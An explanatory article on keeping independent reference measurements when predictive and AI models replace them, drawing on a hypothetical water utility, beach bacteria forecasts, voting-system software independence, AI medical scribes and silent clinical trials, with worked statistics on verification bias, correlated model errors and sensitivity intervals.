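# Keeping an independent check on AI systems that replace a measurement

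## What is lost when a prediction replaces a measurement

A replacement model is a predictive system that an organisation uses in place of a measurement it used to take. Beach managers on Lake Erie post warnings based on rainfall and water clarity, because growing bacteria from a water sample takes most of a day. Some software can report a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist looking at it, and language models now grade text that human raters used to grade. The change often saves time and money, and sometimes it gives better answers. But checking whether the model is right requires something to compare it with, and the old measurement may have been the only comparison available. Once that measurement stops, the model can make errors that don't show up in the records.

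### Measurement, prediction and ground truth

The formal definition of measurement comes from metrology, the science of measuring. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement*, an entry in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines it as a process of obtaining, by experiment, values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. According to a note to the entry, "by experiment" can include models and calculations based on theory, so a result can still count as a measurement if some arithmetic was needed to get it from the instrument's reading. Everyday usage is looser and includes surveys, inspections and expert readings, many of which sort things into categories without assigning a quantity.

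A prediction infers the state of one thing from others that have varied with it in the past. A culture dish detects bacteria in water by growing them, whereas a model that infers their presence from cloudiness and conductivity gives good answers only while those readings keep the same relationship to bacteria as when its developers fitted it. The line between measurement and prediction is not sharp. In *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, Li and Plebani (2026) treat a model that estimates a quantity directly from a signal or an image as a form of measurement, and ask for the same evidence they would require of any laboratory method. A model that turns existing laboratory results into a risk score is usually making a prediction, even if all its inputs are sound measurements.

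A reference measurement is the slower or more expensive method whose result people accept as the standard for judging the model. JCGM defines a reference measurement procedure as one accepted as fit for assessing the results of other procedures. An accepted method can still be wrong. Laboratory cultures fail, radiologists disagree, and Li and Plebani warn that expert consensus is not automatically a higher-level reference standard. Ground truth is the actual state of the thing being measured, which people can learn only through a reference measurement. Machine-learning researchers call the recorded true answers "labels" and a method that works without them "label-free".

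### Why organisations switch, and in what steps

Speed is a common reason to replace a measurement with a prediction, and it can make the prediction the more accurate of the two. Beach managers test for *E. coli* as a sign of sewage, and culturing it takes 18 to 24 hours, according to *Nowcast*, a page from the US Geological Survey (USGS). By then the water has changed, so, as USGS points out, a warning may go up after the beach is safe again and be missing on the day it was needed. The fair comparison for a same-day prediction is therefore the previous day's culture. *Predictive Models*, a page on the same forecasting system, reports that in 2006 the model missed 11 of 26 unsafe days (42%), while relying on the previous day's culture missed 72%. When USGS compared 42 beach models with the previous day's result, 17 of the models met the goal for catching unsafe days, compared with 4 for the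 previous day's result.

Some models predict too poorly to justify their use. *Predicting E. coli concentrations using limited qPCR deployments at Chicago beaches* reports that the city's beaches had 200 episodes of high bacteria in 2015, and that the existing model forecast 14 of them, or 7%. Calculating that figure required measurements from those days.

A shortage of staff can also create pressure to replace a measurement. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30% shortfall of radiologists in the United Kingdom and an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. It cites studies in which software caught over 99% of abnormal X-rays. At that sensitivity, the software recognised only 28% to 67% of the normal ones, so radiologists would still have many to read. A reference measurement can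 also hurt the person measured. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* lists invasive tests among the reasons researchers check only some of their subjects, and a patient benefits from avoiding a needless biopsy.

Replacement usually happens in steps. At first the model assists, and a person still takes every measurement. Then the model runs alongside the old method. In a silent run, staff record the model's output on live cases but do not use it. In parallel running, staff run both methods on the same cases to compare them. The switch is the date from which decisions are based on the model. The old method may end later, when the laboratory contract lapses or the people who knew how to do the work have left.

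UK hospitals have not yet switched to autonomous X-ray reporting, because the rules there require a human signatory. Nash and colleagues point out that the switch would end the discrepancy audits hospitals use to check their reporting, since those audits depend on radiologists reading the films. They suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of the films that the software called normal.

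### The water utility

In a hypothetical example, a water utility takes 50,000 samples a year and cultures every one. It finds that 1,000 are contaminated, and we assume for now that the culture is always right. The utility then tries a model that predicts contamination from sensors in the pipes. The model flags 1,500 samples, of which 900 are contaminated. The other 100 contaminated samples are among the 48,500 it doesn't flag.

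The model catches 900 of 1,000 contaminated samples, so its sensitivity is 90%. Sixty percent of the samples it flags are contaminated. Its miss rate, the share of unflagged samples that are contaminated, is 100 in 48,500, or about 0.2%. These are respectable numbers, so the utility makes the switch and from then on cultures only flagged samples, to confirm them. This cuts the laboratory's work by 97%.

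The next year a contaminant appears that the sensors cannot detect. It adds 300 contaminated samples, and the model flags none of them.

| | Before | With the new contaminant | In the utility's records after the switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged samples | 1,500 | 1,500 | Yes |
| Flagged and contaminated | 900 | 900 | Yes |
| Flags that culture confirms | 60% | 60% | Yes |
| Unflagged and contaminated | 100 | 400 | No |
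| Miss rate | 0.2% | 0.8% | No |
| Share of contamination caught | 90% | 69% | No |

Follow-up cultures still confirm 60% of flags, as before, but the share of contaminated samples that the utility catches has dropped to 900 in 1,300. Every figure that changed depends on samples that nobody cultures any more. Calculating sensitivity from the cultured samples alone wrongly gives 100%, because all 900 contaminated samples among them were flagged.

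Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) as the classic example. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above some threshold, often 4 ng/ml, so they have little information about cancer in men below it.

Illness among customers might eventually reveal the contaminant, but it is a slow and unreliable signal. Nash and colleagues expect the hospital equivalent, adverse event reports, to be insufficient because staff report so few of the problems they have with medical devices.

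### Watching the inputs, the confidence or a second model

The utility still has plenty of sensor data, and the usual first step is to compare this month's readings with last year's. This catches a broken sensor or an unusual season, but it can miss drift, a change over time in the relation between a model's output and the truth, because drift need not alter the inputs. If X is the sensor readings and Y is whether the water is contaminated, input monitoring tracks P(X), how often each reading occurs. The new contaminant changes P(Y|X), the chance of contamination given a reading, without changing P(X).

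Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested four monitors on 1.37 million loans. They tracked the input features, the model's scores, the entropy of its predictions (how spread out they are) and its confidence. When he disturbed the features, the feature monitor rose by as much as 1.84 on an index where a common rule of thumb sets the alarm at 0.2. When he changed only the relation between features and outcomes, none of the four monitors moved at all in any time window. This follows from the monitors' design, since none of them uses the outcomes. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) contains a corresponding theorem for models that rank shares. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same and only their relation to the truth changes, no statistic built from the model's scores alone beats chance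 at detecting the change.

Input monitors also raise false alarms. Solozobov cites work on deployed supply-chain models in which every statistical test for changed inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered to operations.

A model's confidence also cannot reveal a change in the water that leaves the input readings the same, because the model computes both its prediction and its confidence from those readings.

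A second model looks more promising. Suppose the utility buys one, and it too misses 10% of contaminated samples. How much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same samples. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the rate at which both models are wrong together is

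p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the two models' errors are independent (ρ = 0), both miss the same 10 of the original 1,000 contaminated samples, and their disagreement exposes 90 of the first model's 100 misses. They share 37 misses at ρ = 0.3, and at ρ = 1 they share all 100 and never disagree. If the second model reads the same sensors as the first, both miss the 300 new cases.

Organisations often use one language model to check another, but the models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one leaderboard two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. Taking a majority vote did not solve the problem in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where 15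 models together scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%. Buying models from different developers may not help much either. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the rate of shared error from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal states, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

The same paper does find one case where agreement between models can prove a shared error without labels. Suppose two models are asked whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, and this is clear even without knowing which number is larger. The test cannot catch two models that consistently get the comparison backwards, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones.

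### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods go further and estimate current accuracy from old labelled data and new unlabelled cases. Two of them show what such estimates depend on.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. In the last year that the utility cultured every sample, the model was wrong on 700 of 50,000 samples (600 false alarms and 100 misses), an error rate of 1.4%. The method finds the confidence level that exactly 700 of those samples fall below. If 1,000 of the next year's 50,000 samples fall below that level, it estimates an error rate of 2.0%. This assumes that the share of samples below that level still matches the share of errors.

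The other method, importance weighting, reweights the old labelled cases to match the mix of new ones. Say the model was 95% accurate on 5,000 old samples taken after storms and 99% accurate on the other 45,000, or 98.6% overall. If storm samples rise from 10% to 30% of the total, the utility triples their weight, reduces the weight of the rest to match, and gets an estimate of 97.8% without growing any new cultures. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed and that P(Y|X), the probability of each result for a given input, has not. The old data must also cover the kinds of input that now turn up.

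Adding the undetectable contaminant doesn't change the sensor readings, so 700 samples still fall below the confidence level and every weight equals one. Both methods give an accuracy of 98.6%, but the true figure is 98.0% because there are now 1,000 errors.

A better method would not solve this problem, because a year with the contaminant and a year without it produce identical readings. Any calculation from the readings returns the same answer for both years, and that answer is wrong for at least one. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that accuracy on new cases can be determined only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and one's assumptions together uniquely fix P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. They also prove that no single method works for every kind of change. Suppose cloudy samples become more common. Storms may have stirred up silt, which leaves a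 cloudy sample as likely to be contaminated as before, or contamination may have spread, which makes a cloudy sample more likely to be contaminated. The readings can fit both explanations, which call for different corrections.

The estimates can be good where the assumptions roughly hold. On most of their image and text benchmarks, Garg and colleagues' estimates came within 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points of the true accuracy. Errors were larger for new subpopulations, where familiar categories contained kinds of object absent from training, as would happen with a new contaminant. The average error for these ran from about 7 to 18 points in their main tests, and every rival method did worse.

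Later work has made the estimates more accurate but has not removed the limit. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) corrects raw confidence separately for each class, because it tends to be too optimistic. The paper reports 43% less estimation error on real-world classification tasks. Its tool can also estimate sensitivity, which matters for rare events because a model that flagged nothing would have been 98% accurate in the utility's first year. But the correction comes from old labelled data, and the paper mainly addresses changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner. With unchanged readings, the tool would still estimate the utility's sensitivity at about 90%, whatever its true value. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar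 impossibility result for methods that guarantee to cover the true answer at a set rate in every class. Without new labels, such a guarantee can be both valid and useful only with some restriction on P(Y|X).

The remaining option is to pay for some new labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a limited number of labelled cases with many unlabelled ones in each round of monitoring, and detects harmful changes sooner than methods that use either kind alone. The utility would have to resume culturing some unflagged samples. Only about one in 120 of these is contaminated even after the new contaminant arrives, so a few dozen cultures would probably find no contamination.

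## Choosing what to keep, and keeping it independent of the model

The water utility will find it much easier to keep culturing some unflagged samples than to start again after its laboratory contract has lapsed, so it should decide what to keep before the switch. What to keep depends on what people were using the cultures for, which is often more than the planners realise.

### Listing the uses of the old measurement

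The obvious use is the daily decision about whether the water is safe. Other users may never have spoken to the laboratory. The utility can find them through the database's access logs, the reports that quote its figures and the contracts that refer to them. Its list might look like this:

| Use of the cultures | What it needs after the switch |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to warn customers | A fast answer, which the model gives |
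| Reporting to the regulator | Whatever method the rules specify, which may still be culture |
| Training the next version of the model | Recent cultures of both flagged and unflagged samples |
| Calibrating other instruments, such as a portable test kit | Cultures paired with the instrument's readings, from clean water to heavily contaminated |
| Following contamination over ten years | The same method on a random selection of samples each year |
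| Tracing the source of an outbreak | Water or filters from before anyone fell ill |

The ten-year series is easy to break by accident. The utility found 1,000 contaminated samples in its last full year of culturing. Even if the water stays the same, the next point on the chart will be 1,500 if someone counts the model's flags, which would look like a 50% rise in contamination, or 900 if they count only the flags that culture confirmed, which would look like a 10% fall.

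Training data can go wrong in a similar way. The cultures taken after the switch include none of the 300 samples with the new contaminant. If the utility fills the gap by labelling all unflagged samples as clean, it trains the next model to classify water with the new contaminant as clean.

Some uses will not be worth paying for, and the utility can drop them, but it should at least ask the people who rely on them first.

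### Four levels of retention

Suppose the utility still cultures the 1,500 samples the model flags each year, and the new contaminant has arrived, so 400 of the 48,500 unflagged samples are contaminated. What the utility learns about those 400 depends on what else it has kept.

| What the utility keeps | Cultures a year | What it can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The full series | 50,000 | All 400 contaminated samples that the model missed |
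| A random 2,000 of the unflagged samples | 3,500 | About 16 contaminated samples, compared with about 4 before the contaminant arrived |
| A dormant method | 1,500 until a restart | Nothing until someone orders the restart, and nothing about the months before it |
| Frozen material from every sample | 1,500, plus storage | Nothing until someone tests the material, then roughly when the contaminant arrived |

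The random sample requires 4% of the old workload. Scaling up its 16 contaminated samples gives an estimate of 388 among all the unflagged ones. This is close to the true 400, although the count will vary by chance from year to year. The random sample can also supply the ten-year series and some of the training data.

A dormant method is one that staff no longer run routinely but could restart. It is useful when a warning comes from outside the utility's own records, which would not reveal a problem here. Dormant methods become harder to restart as staff leave and suppliers stop making the materials. The 1,500 confirmatory cultures would keep this laboratory in practice, but an organisation that stops measuring altogether needs to pay for occasional trial runs.

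Storing evidence is the cheapest way to make it possible to check past results, provided the evidence survives storage. Bacteria in a bottle die or multiply, so the utility would have to freeze filters and test them for DNA. That test also detects dead bacteria, so it doesn't measure the same thing as a culture. Storage is simpler for X-rays, which a radiologist can read years later, and for text that a language model has graded. The utility could also combine the two cheaper options, using the random sample as a regular check and the frozen filters to find out when a problem began.

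How much of the original measurement can be kept depends partly on the reason for the switch. Beach managers adopted forecasts because cultures were slow, so they can keep culturing every day and use the late results to score the forecasts. Hospitals short of radiologists cannot have every film read as before, so a random sample is more realistic. If the measurement is a biopsy, even a small random sample needs a strong justification.

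### Whether one fault could corrupt both

A retained measurement is a useful check only if it can differ from the model's output when the model is wrong. The test is whether a single fault could corrupt both. The model's own predictions fail this test, and no calculation on them alone can show that the model is correct.

Rivest and Wack (2006), of MIT and the US standards institute NIST, proposed a precise version of the test for elections, which is that voting systems should be software-independent. Under their definition, a system qualifies if no "undetected" fault or alteration in its software could make the result of the election wrong in an "undetectable" way.

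"Undetected" here limits the definition to faults nobody has noticed, since officials can deal with known faults in other ways. An "undetectable" error leaves no evidence that would let anyone discover it. The definition therefore allows faulty software and even a wrong first result, as long as something outside the software can reveal the mistake.

Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, suggests imagining an attacker who can secretly replace any of the software. If the attacker could change the outcome without fear of detection, the system is software-dependent. The attacker also stands for bugs that testing missed. A touchscreen machine that keeps votes only in its memory is software-dependent, because a recount would rely on the same software. An optical scanner is not, because voters mark paper ballots before the machine reads them, and officials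 can later count the ballots by hand.

Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct the outcome without running the election again. This distinction also matters to the utility, because its random sample would reveal that the model was missing more contamination but leave about 384 of the 400 missed samples unidentified. If the utility kept frozen filters from every sample, it could go back and look for the rest.

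Rivest also considers substitutes for a paper record. Testing voting machines in parallel with an election measures their accuracy only approximately, and malicious code might detect the test. Confirming that a machine runs its certified software does not show that the software is free of errors. Officials could run a second vendor's system alongside the first, but he thinks this would be hard to arrange and unlikely to solve the problem. Buyers of a replacement model face similar limits if they rely on a benchmark score, a version check or a second model.

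Paper ballots have to be durable and legible enough to audit, and somebody has to audit them. Rivest would still call an optical-scan system software-independent if officials skipped the audit, because they could have done one, but he thinks they should always do at least a small one. Where a machine prints the ballot, he also has to assume that enough voters read the printout to notice errors. The ballots protect only the vote count, so if an electronic poll book is the only record of how many people voted, officials have to rely on its software to check that the number of ballots is right.

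### How a check loses its independence

A voting-standards glossary quoted in NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* defines an audit as verifying that records from different processes agree, but two records can look separate when they are not.

A check may share an input with the model, as a second model that reads the same sensors does. Even cultures miss the same contamination as the model if technicians take samples only where the utility has sensors, because neither method covers the rest of the pipes.

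A technician taking the reference measurement may also see the model's output, and could lean towards it when a culture plate is doubtful. OIPC BC's *PIPA and AI scribes*, guidance from British Columbia's privacy commissioner, warns that even experts are prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. The utility can have technicians record their result before they see the model's, and can mix flagged and unflagged samples so that technicians can't guess which were flagged.

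Another mistake is to store predictions as if they were measurements. Suppose the utility's database has a single contamination column that holds culture results up to the switch and the model's output afterwards. An analyst who later tests the model against the entries made after the switch will find perfect agreement, because she is comparing the model with itself. Each entry needs a label giving the method, the date and the model version. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* recommends a simple label of this kind for letters that note-taking software has helped to write.

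The vendor that supplies the model may also store the reference results and calculate the accuracy. A single mistake in its files can then affect everything the buyer sees, and the vendor has a commercial interest in a good score. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells health organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. To do that, a buyer needs a contract that lets it choose the audit cases and export the raw evidence and the model's original output.

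### Medical scribes and the erased audio

AI scribes transcribe medical consultations and draft the clinician's notes. The audio recording is the raw evidence, and a person can listen to it to check what the software wrote.

In the Associated Press investigation *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported on errors in Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. Researchers in one study found 187 invented passages in transcripts of more than 13,000 clear audio snippets. Whisper also invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". Researchers could identify such errors because they had recordings to compare with the transcripts.

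More than 30,000 clinicians were using Nabla's scribe, which is based on Whisper. Nabla's chief technology officer, Martin Raison, told the reporters that the tool erased the original audio for "data safety reasons", so nobody could compare the transcripts with what people had said. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth".

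Nabla (2024) replied two days after the article appeared. The company said it had trained its own version of the model on 7,000 hours of annotated medical audio to suppress invented text, and that professional scribes evaluated each new version of its generative model. Clinicians had told it that storing every recording by default would cause more ethical and privacy problems than it solved. Clinicians could instead store the audio of a particular consultation if their employer allowed it and the patient consented.

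Nabla described two main checks for routine use. The first splits each note into separate facts and has a language model look for support for each one in the transcript and the patient's background information. This can catch a claim the software added while summarising, but it is much weaker against transcription errors, because an invented drug in the transcript can count as support for the same drug in the note.

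The other check is the clinician, who reviews the note soon after the visit. Her memory of the conversation is independent of the software, which makes this the better check, but she may miss an omission or a wrong dose in a plausible draft. Nabla also measured performance from clinicians' edits and complaints, which include only the errors they noticed. The company said that users had never reported invented text as a significant issue in 9 million consultations. This is somewhat reassuring about obvious errors but much less so about subtle ones. The stored recordings could not reliably show how common subtle errors were either, because clinicians chose which ones to store and the selection was not random.

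Later evidence is mixed. *Cross-model disagreement as a reference-free signal for prioritizing human review* cites a randomised trial with 238 physicians, in which Nabla's scribe cut documentation time by 9.5%. Clinicians also reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies in AI-generated notes. The paper examines using disagreement between speech-recognition models to choose which transcripts a person should review. A hospital would have to run the models before erasing the audio, and keep the audio long enough for the reviewer to hear it. The method would still miss errors that the models share.

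### What vendors and regulators do with recordings

Retention periods for recordings vary widely. Heidi, another scribe company, says in *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?* that it does not keep audio and never will. The Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reports that UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days and that Microsoft keeps them for up to 90 days with its Dragon Copilot. Policy Options (2026) reports that Sunnybrook, a hospital in Toronto, destroys recordings after 30 days.

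Regulators mostly favour early deletion but also expect someone to check the notes. The Canadian entries below draw on the British Columbia commissioner's guidance and *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines* (2026), a comparison of three provinces by the law firm BLG.

| | Recordings | Checks on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| England | Organisations may delete them once a clinician approves the summary, unless they need them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy | Clinician review of every note, and ongoing audits |
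| Ontario | Best practice is to delete them once a validated summary is on file | Clinician review before the note enters the record |
| British Columbia | Organisations must not keep them after transcription without a clear and reasonable purpose | Clinician review and regular accuracy audits |
| Alberta | Organisations should delete them after transcription and clinician validation | Clinician review |

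England's exception allows for an audit sample. In British Columbia, a clinic could reasonably argue that the regular audits the province's commissioner expects are a clear purpose for keeping some audio. But BLG describes the usual way to comply in the three provinces as deleting all audio and transcripts and keeping only the reviewed note.

Keeping recordings carries privacy and legal risks. The British Columbia commissioner points out that recordings capture biometric details of a person's voice, which are very hard to anonymise, along with personal remarks that a doctor would leave out of a written note. Under NHS England's guidance, a patient can request a copy of a recording, and the organisation must then pause deletion. The US law firm McDermott advises hospitals to consider whether retained recordings count as part of the medical record, which state law may require them to keep.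 *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* adds that a hospital may face legal trouble if a transcript differs from the final note.

But deleting everything at sign-off makes the clinician's review the main safeguard and removes the best evidence of whether it works. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official documents that bear on AI scribes. The 13 that dealt directly with scribes relied heavily on clinician review, but some gave no method for it and no time to do it. One of them, a testing report from South West England, found errors in summaries from every product tested. It also found that the products' accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software, so a good result at purchase may not last.

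### Keeping a few recordings for a short time

A hospital can find out how often its scribe is wrong without keeping every recording. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, propose keeping audio under restricted access until the clinician has validated the transcript, or for a short fixed period reserved for quality checks, and then deleting it irreversibly. They mainly want to audit clinicians' reasoning, and would keep transcripts without patients' names for that purpose. Reviewers can use those transcripts to help check a summary, but the software produced them, so reviewers cannot use them to tell whether the transcription was right once the audio is deleted.

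Suppose a hospital group records 10,000 consultations a month and every patient agrees to a possible accuracy check. After a clinician signs a note, a random draw that neither she nor the vendor controls selects 1% of recordings for audit, and the system erases the rest. Because the draw happens after signing, nobody can give the chosen notes extra care. The system keeps the 100 selected recordings for 14 days. A trained listener who has not seen the note writes down the diagnoses, drugs, doses and plans she hears, then compares her list with both the software's draft and the signed note. The comparison with the draft shows how accurate the software is, and any errors still in the signed note are ones the clinician missed.

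At any one time, the group would hold about 47 recordings for audit, plus those still awaiting a signature. If it kept every recording for 30 days, it would hold 10,000. Keeping fewer recordings puts far fewer patients' privacy at risk, although the risk remains for those whose recordings are kept. The hospital also gets 1,200 independent comparisons a year.

The arrangement depends on telling patients about it. In NHS England's sample wording, clinicians tell patients that the recording will be deleted once the clinician has checked the notes, which would be untrue for the selected 1%. British Columbia requires clinics to tell patients every purpose for which they collect the information, so the consent has to cover the audit. Clinicians need assurances too, and Misrai and colleagues recommend an audit body independent of line management and keeping these audits firmly separate from disciplinary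 action.

Some patients will refuse, and they may differ from those who agree. NHS England warns that scribes may work less well for people with some accents or speech disorders and for people who speak English as a second language. If such patients refuse more often, the audit will make the scribe look better than it is. The hospital can count refusals by clinic and language to see where this might be happening, and use simulated consultations to test the scribe on the kinds of speech missing from the audit sample.

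## Running the model silently before anyone relies on it

In a silent run, the utility records the model's output but doesn't use it. Because the utility still cultures every sample until the switch, it can check the model against a culture in every case without paying for extra laboratory work. Most published examples come from medicine, where a silent run is also called a "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" or "shadow evaluation" (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence, in context*).

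Testing the model on old records is quicker, but it can miss problems that appear only in live use. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, describe software for running silent trials in pathology laboratories. They point out that a model may depend on information in the old records that would not have been available when it had to make its prediction. At the utility, this could be an engineer's next-day correction to a faulty sensor reading.

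### Setting up the run

The utility first freezes the model's version, its alarm threshold and the software that prepares the sensor readings. If the vendor updates the model halfway through, the results will be a mixture from two models.

Before any results arrive, the utility also writes down what would count as a pass. Otherwise managers who have already paid for the model may decide that whatever it scored is good enough. The criteria need to limit false alarms as well as misses, because a model that flags every sample has a sensitivity of 100%.

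The model then has to read from the same live feed it will use after the switch. The software should log each output with a timestamp, the sample's number and the model version, as well as any samples for which the model gave no output. Campanella and colleagues list several ways a model can give no output, such as the system failing to find an eligible case or the computation crashing. A result can also arrive too late to use.

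Leaving out samples for which the model gave no output can make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose the model misses 10 of 100 contaminated samples, 5 of them because a sensor was offline. Excluding those 5 raises its sensitivity from 90% to about 95%, although customers would have had no warning about them. Discarding unclear results causes a similar problem. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for makers of medical tests, warns against this and suggests calculating the figures twice, counting unclear results once as positive and once as negative.

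Nobody who warns customers or reads the culture plates should see the model's output during the silent run. *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* reports a field study in which experts did see the software's output, and acknowledges that this may have exaggerated their agreement with it.

Finally, the utility matches each output to the culture result for the same sample. A silent run can't be scored until the reference results arrive, and some take much longer than a culture. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems and found that outcomes in acute care were usually known within hours or days, while diagnostic and imaging outcomes took weeks.

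### The number of contaminated samples sets the precision

Suppose the silent run covers 5,000 samples, which takes the utility about five weeks. About 2% of samples are contaminated, so the run includes about 100 contaminated ones, and the model detects 90. Its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but another 100 contaminated samples would probably give a slightly different figure. The score interval, which FDA uses in its examples, puts a range on this:

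(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.9, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The number n is 100, because only contaminated samples can show whether the model catches contamination. The interval runs from about 83% to 94%.

| Silent samples | Contaminated | Detected | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000, if only 0.2% are contaminated | 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% |
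| 5,000 | 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% |
| 20,000 | 400 | 360 | 87% to 93% |

The 4,900 clean samples give a precise estimate of the false alarm rate. If the model flags 60 of them, it correctly leaves 98.8% unflagged, with an interval of 98.4% to 99.0%. A large run can therefore measure false alarms precisely while the miss rate remains uncertain. The oral cancer study had only 16 high-risk lesions in its main analysis, which limited the precision of its sensitivity estimate.

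The pass criteria should specify whether the estimate or the lower end of its interval has to reach the target. If the utility wants to be reasonably sure that sensitivity is at least 85%, detecting 90 of 100 isn't enough, and the model would have to detect 92.

The formula also assumes that the samples are independent. If twenty contaminated samples come from one burst pipe, the utility learns little more from them than from a single sample, so it should count separate contamination events as well as samples.

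### The kidney model that flagged every scan

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports an early silent trial, run on live data, of a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. Some cases resolve on their own, but others need surgery. The model used an ultrasound image to predict which kidneys were obstructed and would need surgery, and the team hoped it would spare some children invasive tests.

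The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one 90% of the time. From August to December 2020, researchers ran it on new patients while the clinical team treated them as usual without seeing the predictions. On 523 kidney scans, 136 of them obstructed, the AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The model flagged every scan, so its sensitivity was 100%, above the team's 90% target, but its specificity, the share of unobstructed kidneys it left unflagged, was zero.

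The new patients were younger, and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and read them in again, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The earlier test could not have revealed this, because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

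The researchers had already used the silent data to find and fix the fault, so a good score on the same data was weak evidence that the fix would work elsewhere. They retrained the model on the old and new data together and ran it silently on another 711 scans. The AUROC was 0.91, so the model could clearly distinguish obstructed from unobstructed kidneys. Its sensitivity was 97%, but its specificity was 54%, which means it still flagged almost half of the unobstructed kidneys.

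The reported interval for that sensitivity, 93% to 100%, is probably too narrow because Kwong and colleagues treated repeated scans of the same child as independent. The 75 obstructed scans in the second run came from only 28 children.

Newer systems can also do worse in a silent run. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, used language models to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of events a system catches with the share of its alerts that are right. The system scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects in old notes. In three months of silent use on 884 notes, it scored 0.72 for current events, but this figure also covers judgements about severity and cause, so the two scores aren't strictly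 comparable. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in how clinicians wrote notes and in the mix of cases.

Some models perform about as well in a silent run as they did in earlier testing. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, covering 1,052 admissions. The model classified stays as short or long with a mean accuracy of 78%, consistent with its earlier test.

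### Settling disagreements without hiding shared errors

Kwong and colleagues judged their model by whether a child had surgery, which depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. Cultures can be wrong too, although the water example has so far assumed they are right. In the 5,000-sample run, the model and the culture disagree on 70 samples: 60 are contaminated according to the model alone and 10 according to the culture alone. An obvious next step is to send those 70 samples to a better laboratory.

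This is a good way to learn why the two methods differ. It goes wrong if the utility then corrects the 70 results, leaves the other 4,930 alone and recalculates the model's accuracy. FDA calls the practice discrepant resolution and advises against it, because two methods can agree and both be wrong. Its worked example has 220 patients, each with a result from a new test, an older test and a reference standard:

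| New test | Older test | Patients | Truly positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

The new test caught 44 of the 51 true positives, or 86%. Someone who re-examined only the nine disagreements would assume that all 40 shared positives were right and add the 5 that only the new test caught. With one confirmed miss, they would calculate the new test's sensitivity as 45 in 46, or 98%. They would never find the six patients whom both tests missed.

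Re-examination made the estimate worse here, since the new test had caught 91% of the older test's positives before any corrections. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) shows, however, that either the original or the corrected estimate can be closer to the truth, depending on where the older test's errors fall. But correcting only the disagreements can never lower the apparent agreement, and the FDA points out that even settling them with a coin flip would raise it.

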